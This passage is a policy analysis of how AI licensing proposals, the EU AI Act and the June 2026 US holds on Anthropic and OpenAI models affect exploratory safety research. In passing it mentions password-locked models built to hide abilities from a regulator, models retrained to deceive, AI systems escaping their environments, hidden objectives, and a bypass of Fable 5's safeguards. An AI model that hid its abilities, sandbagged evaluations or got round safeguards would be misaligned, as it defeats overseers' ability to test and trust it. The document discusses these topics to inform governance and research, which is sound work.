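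*The Data Analytics Journey* (Austin, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) examines how auditors, company managers, regulators and technology affect one another. It reports regulators' concern that one practice associated with data analytics might compromise auditors' independence and reduce audit quality. Such disapproval could discourage auditors from experimenting, but it isn't direct evidence that fear of inspection held them back.

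Auditors adopted the new tools to some extent before the rules changed. Austin and colleagues report that audit firms were promising to invest $9 billion in data analytics, and the PCAOB's own research found that some auditors were expanding their use of it. *Enhancing Audit Quality Through Technology-Adaptable Audit Standards* (Lizarraga, 2024) attributes this growth to better tools and easier access to data. Inspection therefore did not prevent adoption, although it may have slowed it. Firms also needed time to train staff and obtain usable data from clients.

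The board amended its standards in 2024 to address these tools more specifically. According to the Federal Register (2024), the amendments are meant to make auditors less likely to issue an opinion without enough evidence when they use the tools. Clearer rules could also encourage cautious auditors to use them, because they would know what an inspector expects. But that clarity took fourteen years to arrive, and AI evaluators may have to change their tools within months.

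### Why an accepted method is safer for the evaluator

Laboratories and auditors both risk more blame for missing a problem with an untried method than with the accepted one. If they used the accepted method, they can say that they did what any competent evaluator would have done, but if they used an untried one, they have to defend that choice as well as the mistake. They may therefore prefer the accepted method even when they believe the new one is better.

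Suppose an AI evaluator tests 100 dangerous models. The accepted test misses 20 of them and a new test misses 10, but a regulator punishes 5% of misses with the accepted test and 50% of misses with the new one. The invented figures give this result:

| Test | Dangerous models missed | Chance of punishment per miss | Expected punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| New | 10 | 50% | 5 |

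The new test protects the public better but exposes the evaluator to five times as many punishments. If the regulator punished the same share of misses with either test, the evaluator would do better with the new one. The incentive to keep using the accepted test therefore comes from how a regulator assigns blame, and licensing and inspection don't necessarily create it. A regulator could reduce it by judging whether an evaluator had good reason to choose a method, and by punishing careless use of the accepted test as readily as careless use of a new one.

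Officials can have a similar incentive. A regulator who approves a chemical based on a GLP study can defend the decision by citing an international standard, but one who relies on a new measurement also has to defend the measurement, as EFSA has had to do since 2023.

Neither case proves that blame avoidance was the main cause of delay. Tyl says that guideline studies leave out unvalidated techniques because the rules require validated ones, and audit standards required sampling. Evaluators could follow such rules without fearing blame. Many also have a legitimate scientific reason to wait, since the AuditBench results showed that some new methods don't work.

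### What would show blame avoidance among AI evaluators

The clearest sign of suppression would be an AI evaluator that trusted a new test and was free to use it, but left it out of work that a regulator would inspect. Researchers could compare the tests an evaluator runs for official reports with those it runs for its own research or for private clients. Comparing work by the same evaluator would largely rule out differences in skill as an explanation. Researchers would also have to account for cost, because an evaluator might leave a test out of official work only because nobody would pay for it.

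A change in a regulator's guidance would provide another test. If the regulator announced that evaluators could use a method the law had always allowed, and its use then rose sharply with no change in its price or the evidence for it, fear of blame would be a likely reason evaluators had avoided it. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments could allow a similar test in auditing. Researchers could check whether the use of data analytics grew most at the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, though those are also the largest firms and have the most money for software.

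An experiment could separate fear of inspection from cost more directly. Researchers could give evaluators the same imaginary model, budget and choice of tests, and tell a randomly chosen half that an inspector would review their work. If that half chose established tests more often than the other half, the prospect of inspection would be the cause. The answers would show what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do when their licence is at stake.

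Evaluators would also have good reason to be cautious about new tests if regulators punished misses with them more often than equally careless misses with accepted tests. If inspected evaluators adopted reliable new tests as quickly as comparable uninspected evaluators, that would be evidence against the mechanism, and regulators could worry less about blame and more about the rules and costs that slow exploratory work.

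## Proposals to license frontier AI developers, and the European alternative

Most proposals to license frontier AI would regulate the companies that develop it, whereas the rules for chemical testing and company audits mainly regulate the people who do the checking. The proposals differ in when a developer would need permission: before training a model, before its own staff use it, or before releasing it to the public. The earlier a developer needs permission, the more exploratory safety work the rule could delay. The European Union requires no such licence, but it imposes duties on companies that offer the largest models and exempts some research.

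### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency. The agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). An "effort" could mean training a model, using it inside the company or selling it. In written answers to the senators, quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), Altman supported risk assessments before deployment, which suggests he was thinking mainly of release.

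A threshold based on capabilities would be awkward for experimenters. A team can calculate in advance how much computation it will use, but it learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. If the agency had licensed training on this basis, the team would have had to guess the result of its experiment to decide whether to apply.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that September. To keep its licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the regulator could audit companies that applied for one. These conditions concern how the company is run, so a safety team would not need permission for each model it built. As with ISO 9000, the effect on the team would depend on whether auditors checked its everyday procedures.

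In the same year, Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to release a model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They gave three reasons for a development licence. Someone could steal or leak a model before release. Developers often let their staff and paid testers use a model first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also use a model to create other products without ever releasing it. A development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. A safety team could meet all three conditions without asking anyone to approve its methods.

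Anderljung and colleagues' advice on finished models could affect experiments more. They sort models by risk, and their example of the highest-risk category is an assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture without help. They say the developer should keep such a model off the market, guard it and consider deleting it. Anyone who experiments on it further should consult independent safety experts and might need a regulator's approval. Researchers could learn a great deal about dangerous abilities from such a model, and deleting it would end that work. Requiring approval seems reasonable when an accident could start a pandemic, provided that the regulator can answer within weeks.

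Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 justified licensing. They wanted governments to wait for evidence of potential large-scale harm that other rules could not control before requiring licences, and to keep the burden lowest for organisations with few resources. They also suggested that governments fund research on emerging risks and offer academics computing power, which would help exploratory research with or without licensing.

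The legal analyst Gregory Smith added an earlier stage in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). In his example, Microsoft could need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI could need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. He also points out that a regulator could refuse a release licence because of how the developer had trained the model. Release licences can therefore influence training without formally covering it. That influence would matter little for a model that a safety team built only to study, since nobody would apply to release it.

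### Approval modelled on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new aircraft designs. It would apply to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no model had reached when the proposal appeared in August 2024. In aviation, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA on a list of requirements for a new design, then tests prototypes to show that the design meets them. The requirements can be very precise. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get additional requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32.

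A developer would first report how much computation it planned to use. If this exceeded the threshold, it would apply for authorisation to train. In the application, the developer would describe the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centre, and predict how well the model would perform at several points during training. While the model trained, the regulator would write the requirements and the developer would plan tests to meet them. The developer would then run the tests, and the regulator would repeat some of them. Approval would come with a document stating where and how the developer could use the model. Any other use would be illegal, including use by the developer's own staff.

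Whether a safety experiment would have to go through this process depends on what counts towards the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Retraining a published model with 70 billion parameters to deceive, using 10 million tokens, would therefore take about 4 × 10^18 operations, or one 24-millionth of the threshold. If the original training also counts, and used 15 trillion tokens, it adds about 6 × 10^24 operations, which still leaves the total far below 10^26.

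*Certified Safe* would treat the same retraining of a frontier model differently, because it counts both the original training and any later adjustment towards the threshold. If the original training had already passed 10^26, even a tiny experiment would produce a model above the threshold. The regulator could handle small changes to existing models without a full review board, but the proposal does not set out a separate route for research. A safety team at a frontier developer might therefore need authorisation for an afternoon's retraining that a university group could do on a smaller model without it.

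The regulator could also extend the rules to models below the threshold if they had a new architecture, new kinds of input or output, or unusual projected abilities. Unfamiliar work would face stricter control than familiar work of the same size, as new kinds of medical device do.

Two other rules could discourage exploration inside the process. If a model performed outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its predictions, and the regulator could pause training in extreme cases. Safety researchers often hope for surprising results, but the developer would have a commercial reason to avoid them. And if a model failed a requirement, retraining it would mean repeating a large share of the tests. *Certified Safe* says developers might prefer to restrict where they used the model. If a team discovered late in the process a better way to make the model safe, its employer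 might not want to apply it until the next model.

The proposal would also create work for people who invent tests. Its regulator would build a private collection of experiments, so that developers could not prepare for them, and would have full access to each model's internals. A developer with a more reliable test might win approval sooner. *Certified Safe* rates the two most important scientific tasks, listing adequate requirements and showing that a model meets them, as still needing significant work.

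Some of that work would involve deliberately flawed models. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could cheat by giving the regulator a "password-locked" model, which hides its abilities unless a user enters a secret phrase. Researchers have built such models to show that this is possible. A regulator that made these experiments difficult would be less likely to detect the trick.

### Proposals that also prohibit some AI

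ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into regulators. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would create three licences. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. Data centres and cloud companies would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would need a third, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application did not significantly increase the model's abilities.

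The computing licence would cover many more places than the training licence. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can together perform 10^17 operations a second, and running continuously they would take more than three years to reach 10^25 operations. A university with a cluster of this size would need a computing licence and would have to check who used its computers, although it could hardly train a model large enough to need a training licence. The checks might be a modest burden, since universities already know their own researchers.

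The prohibitions could restrict exploratory work more, because they would apply to models of any size. They would ban AI systems that can escape the environment their developers assigned to them, and would bar AI systems from improving other AI systems. To build any system, developers would need a "safety case", a robust argument that the system will not use dangerous abilities. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licence and its models and face prosecution.

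ControlAI would forbid models from having the ability to escape a sealed computer. A team that tests for this ability and finds it has made a valuable discovery, but has also produced evidence that its employer broke the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law that applied only once a model had dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for those properties and disclosing them. ControlAI's short brief includes no exemption for research, though a full bill could add one. The ban on AI systems that improve others would also need careful wording. An automated investigator like the one in AuditBench could examine a model, but using another AI system to correct the flaw it found might be illegal.

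The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, went further in a draft international agreement in 2025. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and report any run above 10^22 before it started. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or reduces the hardware needed to train it, because needing less hardware would weaken limits based on computing power. An international body could make exceptions, including for safety evaluations.

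That exception would help a team that wanted to run a recognised evaluation, but it would give less certainty to researchers whose work could serve both purposes. For example, a study of how models learn might reveal a way to detect hidden objectives and also a way to train models more cheaply. Officials would have to decide which result was more likely before anyone had done the study. But a halt would also slow the changes that make safety tools go out of date, so researchers could spend longer on each problem. They would have no newer models to study, though the halt would also keep such models from people who might misuse them.

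The table applies the four designs to two experiments. Its last two columns are inferences, since none of the proposals describes these experiments.

| Proposal | When permission is needed | Retraining a small model to deceive | Retraining a frontier model to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Before wide release, and perhaps before development | Free to proceed | May need approval if the model poses severe risks |
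| *Certified Safe* | Before training, and again before internal use or release | Free to proceed, unless the regulator singles out a new design | Needs authorisation if the original training passed the threshold |
| ControlAI | Before training, operating a large data centre or building on a licensed model | No training licence, but the prohibitions apply | May need an application licence, and the prohibitions apply |
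| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Before training above 10^22 operations, with a ban above 10^24 | Free to proceed, unless the research is restricted | Limited to existing models, apart from exceptions |

### Who would be left to do the research?

The Brookings article is by a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. He thinks licences mainly benefit the companies that hold them. Broadcasters originally had to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but over time the industry persuaded the government to weaken or remove many of those duties, while the licences continued to keep competitors out. He expects the same to happen if the largest AI developers are licensed.

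The government has to limit the number of radio licences because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interference. An AI regulator could license every developer that met its standards, which weakens the comparison. Licensing could still protect large companies through its cost, as Rogers found with medical devices, where firms new to the FDA responded most when approval became easier. The danger for exploratory research is that fewer developers would mean fewer independent safety teams with their own ideas about where to look.

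*Certified Safe* treats the burden on small firms as a problem governments can readily solve, for example with subsidies. It presents outdated thresholds as the more serious problem. Gopher, the best language model of 2021 in the paper's comparison, had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, Mistral had released a model with only 7 billion parameters that did better on a standard exam for AI models. If the resources needed to produce dangerous abilities fall as sharply, a fixed threshold will miss models it ought to cover. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will exceed the threshold, and eventually some academic ones may too.

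Developers have also found ways of improving models that a training-compute threshold measures poorly. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which spends more computation on a question before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill of that year.

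Even the computation used in training is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include a training run that failed and had to restart, or an experimental technique that did not improve the model. If failed attempts count, a team that tries ten new methods will reach the threshold sooner than one that repeats a method it trusts, which could make teams less willing to explore. But excluding failed attempts could let a developer stay below the threshold by describing ordinary training as a failed experiment.

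Critics also object that licensing could limit which models safety researchers can study. Researchers outside the large companies often depend, as the AuditBench team did, on models whose developers have published the weights. A developer can't recall published weights, so it has a strong reason to keep them private if a regulator holds it responsible for later misuse. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers should not publish weights until doing so appears sufficiently safe. If this became a licence condition, universities might have only older or foreign models to study. They would remain free to do research, but would know less and less about the models the public used.

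Supporters of licensing can reply that most academic experiments are far too small to need permission. The 70-billion-parameter example stays below the training thresholds of both *Certified Safe* and ControlAI, even counting the original training. This is a good answer to the fear that universities would need permission for every experiment, but not to the worry about access, because researchers need someone else to train and publish the model first.

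Anderljung and colleagues want outside testers to have enough time, money and access to search widely for failures, and a regulator could require developers to provide all three as a condition of their licence. But developers or officials would choose the testers, whereas anyone can study a model whose weights are published.

Supporters also argue that licensing gives developers a reason to produce safety evidence. Smith proposes that regulators license only developers that have tested their models rigorously during training and before release, and that they require further tests after release. He acknowledges that the science of evaluation is at an early stage and that developing the necessary methods would take significant research and investment. Carpenter and Ezell made a similar argument about the FDA, whose power to refuse a drug leads companies to run more trials. This incentive would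 lead to new methods only if officials rejected weak tests and considered unfamiliar ones.

### Regulating large companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on their size rather than models based on their computation. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They compare this with bank regulation, because a bank's products change quickly and can become risky through the bank's later actions, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. Spending is also likely to change more slowly than the technical features of models, and is easier for legislators to follow.

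The law would then not apply to a university, a charity or a small company, whatever experiment it ran. Such an organisation could use a new architecture, repeat a failed run or retrain a very large model without checking whether it had crossed a technical threshold. This would protect exploratory work better than the aircraft model, in which an unusual design can attract attention. The definition also removes the need to guess a model's abilities in advance, because a company knows its own budget.

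Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover a company's risky activities as a whole, including training, internal use, security and protection against disloyal employees. Safety teams at the largest developers could therefore face wider regulation than under a release licence. Even a small deceptive model might fall within the rules if the company connected it to important systems. The proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be, from requiring companies to disclose what they did to inspecting them constantly, as nuclear power plants are inspected. Strict rules could heavily burden in-house safety teams, even if they spared everyone else.

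The form of disclosure Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would suit exploratory work fairly well. At regular intervals, a company would report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found and how it had looked for them. It would report at other times only before a major decision, such as one likely to make its systems much more capable. A team that built 56 flawed models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, could cover them in one report. Under a law that required a disclosure for each new model, someone would first have to decide whether each of the 56 counted as new.

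Regulation would cover the company whatever it found, so the company also could not escape it by avoiding tests that might reveal a dangerous ability. It could still have other reasons to avoid those tests, such as bad publicity or stricter conditions.

Companies might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Dangerous models could also become cheap enough for small developers to build, and the threshold would then exempt dangerous development as well as useful safety research. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good solution for risky models behind the frontier, and suggest that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure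 more resilient.

### The European Union's research exemptions

Companies can train and release general-purpose AI models in the European Union without a licence or prior approval. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can demand information, restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines.

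Two exemptions protect research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A deceptive model that a university builds and studies in its own laboratory fits this description well. The word "sole" makes the exemption narrower for companies, because a safety team's research on a model doesn't exempt the model if the company also sells it.

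Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The company's team could therefore retrain an unreleased model to deceive, or try an untested auditing method on it, without having to show that the model had no commercial purpose. Other European laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Researchers could let an AI agent negotiate with simulated customers, but would need to check the Act's other rules before letting it negotiate with real ones. This boundary is sensible because members of the public haven't agreed to take part in the experiment. It could still affect exploratory research, since a model that detects a simulation may behave differently in it.

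The effect of publication is less certain. An earlier legal analysis argued that publishing a research model could end its exemption. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing. A university that posts a flawed model for other scientists therefore has a better case for keeping the exemption than a company that does the same, but researchers who work with companies may be unsure whether their activity counts as commercial.

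The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models reduce this risk for experiments that modify existing models. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In the 70-billion-parameter example, retraining uses less than a millionth of the original computation. *Certified Safe*, by contrast, would add the original computation to the retrained model's total. The guidelines leave some questions about publication open, because the Act also has separate rules for complete AI systems.

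### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, though it must still obey the Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk, explicitly covers exploratory work. Signatories promise to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and the Code lists model organisms (deliberately flawed models) among the methods they can use. A company's safety team could therefore present a study of such models as part of compliance.

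Signatories also agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the additional uncertainty when they assess the risk. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also weakens the developer's incentive to help new evaluators get started.

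The Code requires no licence or accreditation for evaluators. They need expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. A university group could qualify without applying to a regulator, though the experience and security requirements would still be obstacles for newcomers. The developer decides whether a team qualifies. This is more flexible than an official register, but it lets the developer prefer evaluators whose methods it already knows.

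Signatories agree that, after releasing a model, they will give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards is especially useful for exploratory research, because safeguards can hide an ability without removing it. Signatories also promise not to retaliate by legal or technical means against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the developer's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

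This protection addresses the fear of sanctions more directly than any of the licensing proposals do. But it comes from a promise by companies that chose to sign, and it covers the evaluators they give access to. A researcher outside the programme who tests a model through an ordinary customer account can't assume the promise applies.

The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026. Two months is too short for an effect on research to appear in publications, so it is too early to say whether the European route has preserved or suppressed exploratory research. Changes in outside researchers' access to models may provide earlier evidence. Researchers could count how many outside teams each signatory admitted before and after enforcement began, how many of those teams were new to the work, and how many designed their own tests. Meta, which refused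 to sign, could serve as a rough comparison, although it also differs from the signatories in other ways.

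## US government control of model releases since June 2026

Neither US nor EU law requires companies to get permission before releasing a frontier model. In June 2026, however, the US government held back three models within two weeks. It used export law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It published no criteria for either decision. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, argued that this amounted to licensing. He also thought it would slow progress on safety, because developers learn how to protect a model by letting many people use it.

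### An executive order that ruled out licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump was about to sign an executive order on the subject in late May but abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

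The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together. The same section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

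The order could affect who studies a new model first, although it doesn't require safety teams to ask permission for experiments. The trusted partners are meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so a power company is a more obvious choice than a university group that looks for hidden objectives. The order doesn't forbid developers from admitting such a group early, but a developer that follows the framework might make it wait until the government has finished.

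### How the government held back three models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access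 to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. To stop the technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests.

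The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave general reasons. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach people who shouldn't have it. He also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and dealing with security problems.

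OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement and an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public that month.

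| Model | Who lost or lacked access | For how long | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | By law, foreign nationals; in practice, everyone | 19 days | National security, without details |
| Mythos 5 | The same | 14 days for some American organisations, longer for other partners | National security, without details |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except a small group of partners | At least 12 days | A government request, without published criteria |

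Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. They would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. The White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

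### Was this licensing?

Ball set out his view in late June in *What Should Be Done*, an article in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He had contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy while working at the White House, and he and Ramakrishnan wrote the proposal to regulate large companies. He had an interest in the question because the government was holding back a model from his employer, OpenAI, though he notes that the article doesn't represent OpenAI's views. He was also defending the release of a competitor's model.

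The controls on Fable and Mythos were a license in the strict sense. In his letter withdrawing them, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" to export the models. He also mentioned "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear, since OpenAI agreed to a request. But it did so two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market, and the Center for American Progress argues that this amounted to a threat.

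The legal power for both decisions came from export regulations, and the framework in the executive order didn't exist yet. Lawyers doubt that the regulations give the government this much power. People who use Fable send it text and get text back, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. The Harvard Law Review calls the regulations a "strained fit". It points out that the answers a model might give don't exist yet, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access of this kind is not a release of technology. The department could more easily have controlled the models if its list of restricted exports had covered model weights. A Biden administration rule would have added them, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

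An article in Just Security predicted that the courts would quickly block any permit system that no statute authorized. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, and had its models back in less than three weeks. A company in that position has little reason to sue, even if it would probably win, because it earns much of its return on a model in the first few months after release.

Ball mainly complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission, including the officials who granted it. He expected them to refuse every request for a public release until they had a safety standard, but they let both Fable and GPT-5.6 go ahead before finishing the framework. His complaint about unknown requirements has held up better. Developers may now know what the framework contains, but outside researchers don't, and they can't design better tests for requirements they haven't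 seen. Stern found that even medical device makers waited longer when nobody had settled what their applications should contain.

Officials have good reasons to keep part of a test secret, because developers could prepare for questions they knew and attackers might learn which abilities the government considers most useful. But officials could publish the threshold for restricting a model, the deadline for their decision and the appeals procedure without revealing any questions.

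### Do safeguards improve only through wide use?

Ball compared AI safety with cybersecurity, which nobody could have worked out in advance when people first wrote software. He thought Anthropic was right to release Fable with cautious safeguards, although he disagreed with some of them. He believed the company could then have improved the safeguards quickly, but only with data from large numbers of real users.

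A simple calculation supports him. If a safeguard fails on one request in a million, a preview that handles 100,000 requests has about a 10% chance of revealing the failure, whereas ten million requests would produce it about ten times. Real users also ask for things that no tester would think of.

Skilled testers, however, choose their requests deliberately, so they can find serious failures in far fewer attempts. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers, another expert team, still found the bypass that alarmed the government. This is a reason to admit a wider range of testers, but only a weak reason to admit the whole public.

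Anthropic's next step tests Ball's claim more directly. It improved the safeguards while Fable was unavailable, and the new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic could do this without public use because it had an example of the attack and could generate variations on it. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Developers can measure this kind of error in a laboratory only if they can guess what ordinary programmers will ask. Ball's argument therefore seems stronger for false alarms than for known attacks.

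The evidence from Fable's biology safeguards is more mixed. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define a dangerous request, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. It doesn't credit user data, though questions people had asked since June may well have helped. The safeguards improved after a wide release, as Ball would expect, but experts could have done much of this work before it.

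Anthropic's approach to biology also let the public use Fable for other subjects while the company worked on safeguards for the riskiest one. Anthropic estimates that perfecting those safeguards first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

A developer's own staff can find other failures by using the model. They give it long and difficult tasks, often with access to important systems, and they are well placed to notice if it does something it wasn't asked to do. But they don't represent the public well, and few of them will try to commit fraud with it. Partners in a limited preview are unrepresentative too. The organisations that first received Mythos could report how well it found flaws in their software, but had no reason to disguise an attack as research. OpenAI's partners also knew that the government had their names, which would discourage anyone tempted to misuse GPT-5.6.

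A developer could learn more from a limited release by widening it in stages and measuring the failure rate at each stage. This would work for failures that are common enough to show up early and mild enough to correct afterwards. It is a bad way to learn whether a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, because a single success could be a disaster.

Researchers also learn little from wide use about the behaviours that much exploratory research studies. A model with a secret loyalty might behave normally for nearly all its users, who could not examine its internal activity. The most effective tool in AuditBench only prompted the model and read its answers, but the investigator was using it to look for hidden behaviour, which ordinary users rarely do. Ball's argument is about safeguards against misuse. Delaying a public launch would do less harm to research on hidden objectives,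 provided researchers could study the model in the meantime.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The government had a serious reason to act. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept users of Fable from the same abilities. Three days after the launch, officials learned of a way to bypass the safeguards, and they may not have known how much more the bypass could unlock. Ball agrees that the administration is right to worry about catastrophic risks. The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the new system, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

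Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could write the same exploit code. The company stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others could check the finding. Officials could have made the same comparison before they sent the letter, unless they thought the danger was too urgent to wait a few days.

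Most of the critics want the government to have the power to stop a dangerous release, but with clear limits. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision the worst form of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the model. Anthropic asked for a process set out in statute, with technical evidence for each decision. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. A second article in Just Security praises the government's benchmark as a sound basis for review and objects instead that the order made the review voluntary.

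*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that an emergency order take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The letter to Anthropic arrived on a Friday afternoon, so under this rule the government would have had to go to court by Monday afternoon or let Fable return. The FRONTIER Act also provides for emergency orders.

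Outside emergencies, ARI would have a regulator publish minimum standards and revise them regularly, drawing partly on independent research. That would give researchers a way to get a better test into the rules, which a secret framework doesn't. But ARI's standards would cover use inside a company as well as public release. Unless the regulator wrote an exception for research, a safety team at a large developer might have to show that a frontier model it had made deceptive still met the standards.

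### What happened to safety research

No published study appears to have counted the safety projects that the June decisions delayed, stopped or made possible. The effect of two or three weeks without a model would be hard to detect in publications. The available evidence concerns access, testing and what people may publish.

Researchers who studied Fable through ordinary accounts lost access for 19 days. The government's complaint was about a product for the public, but the order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. Any of them who worked on safety could not lawfully study the company's most capable models until the order was lifted. Anthropic has not said whether this interrupted any research. A control on release can therefore restrict experiments inside a company too, if the law behind it treats giving a foreign colleague access to a model as an export.

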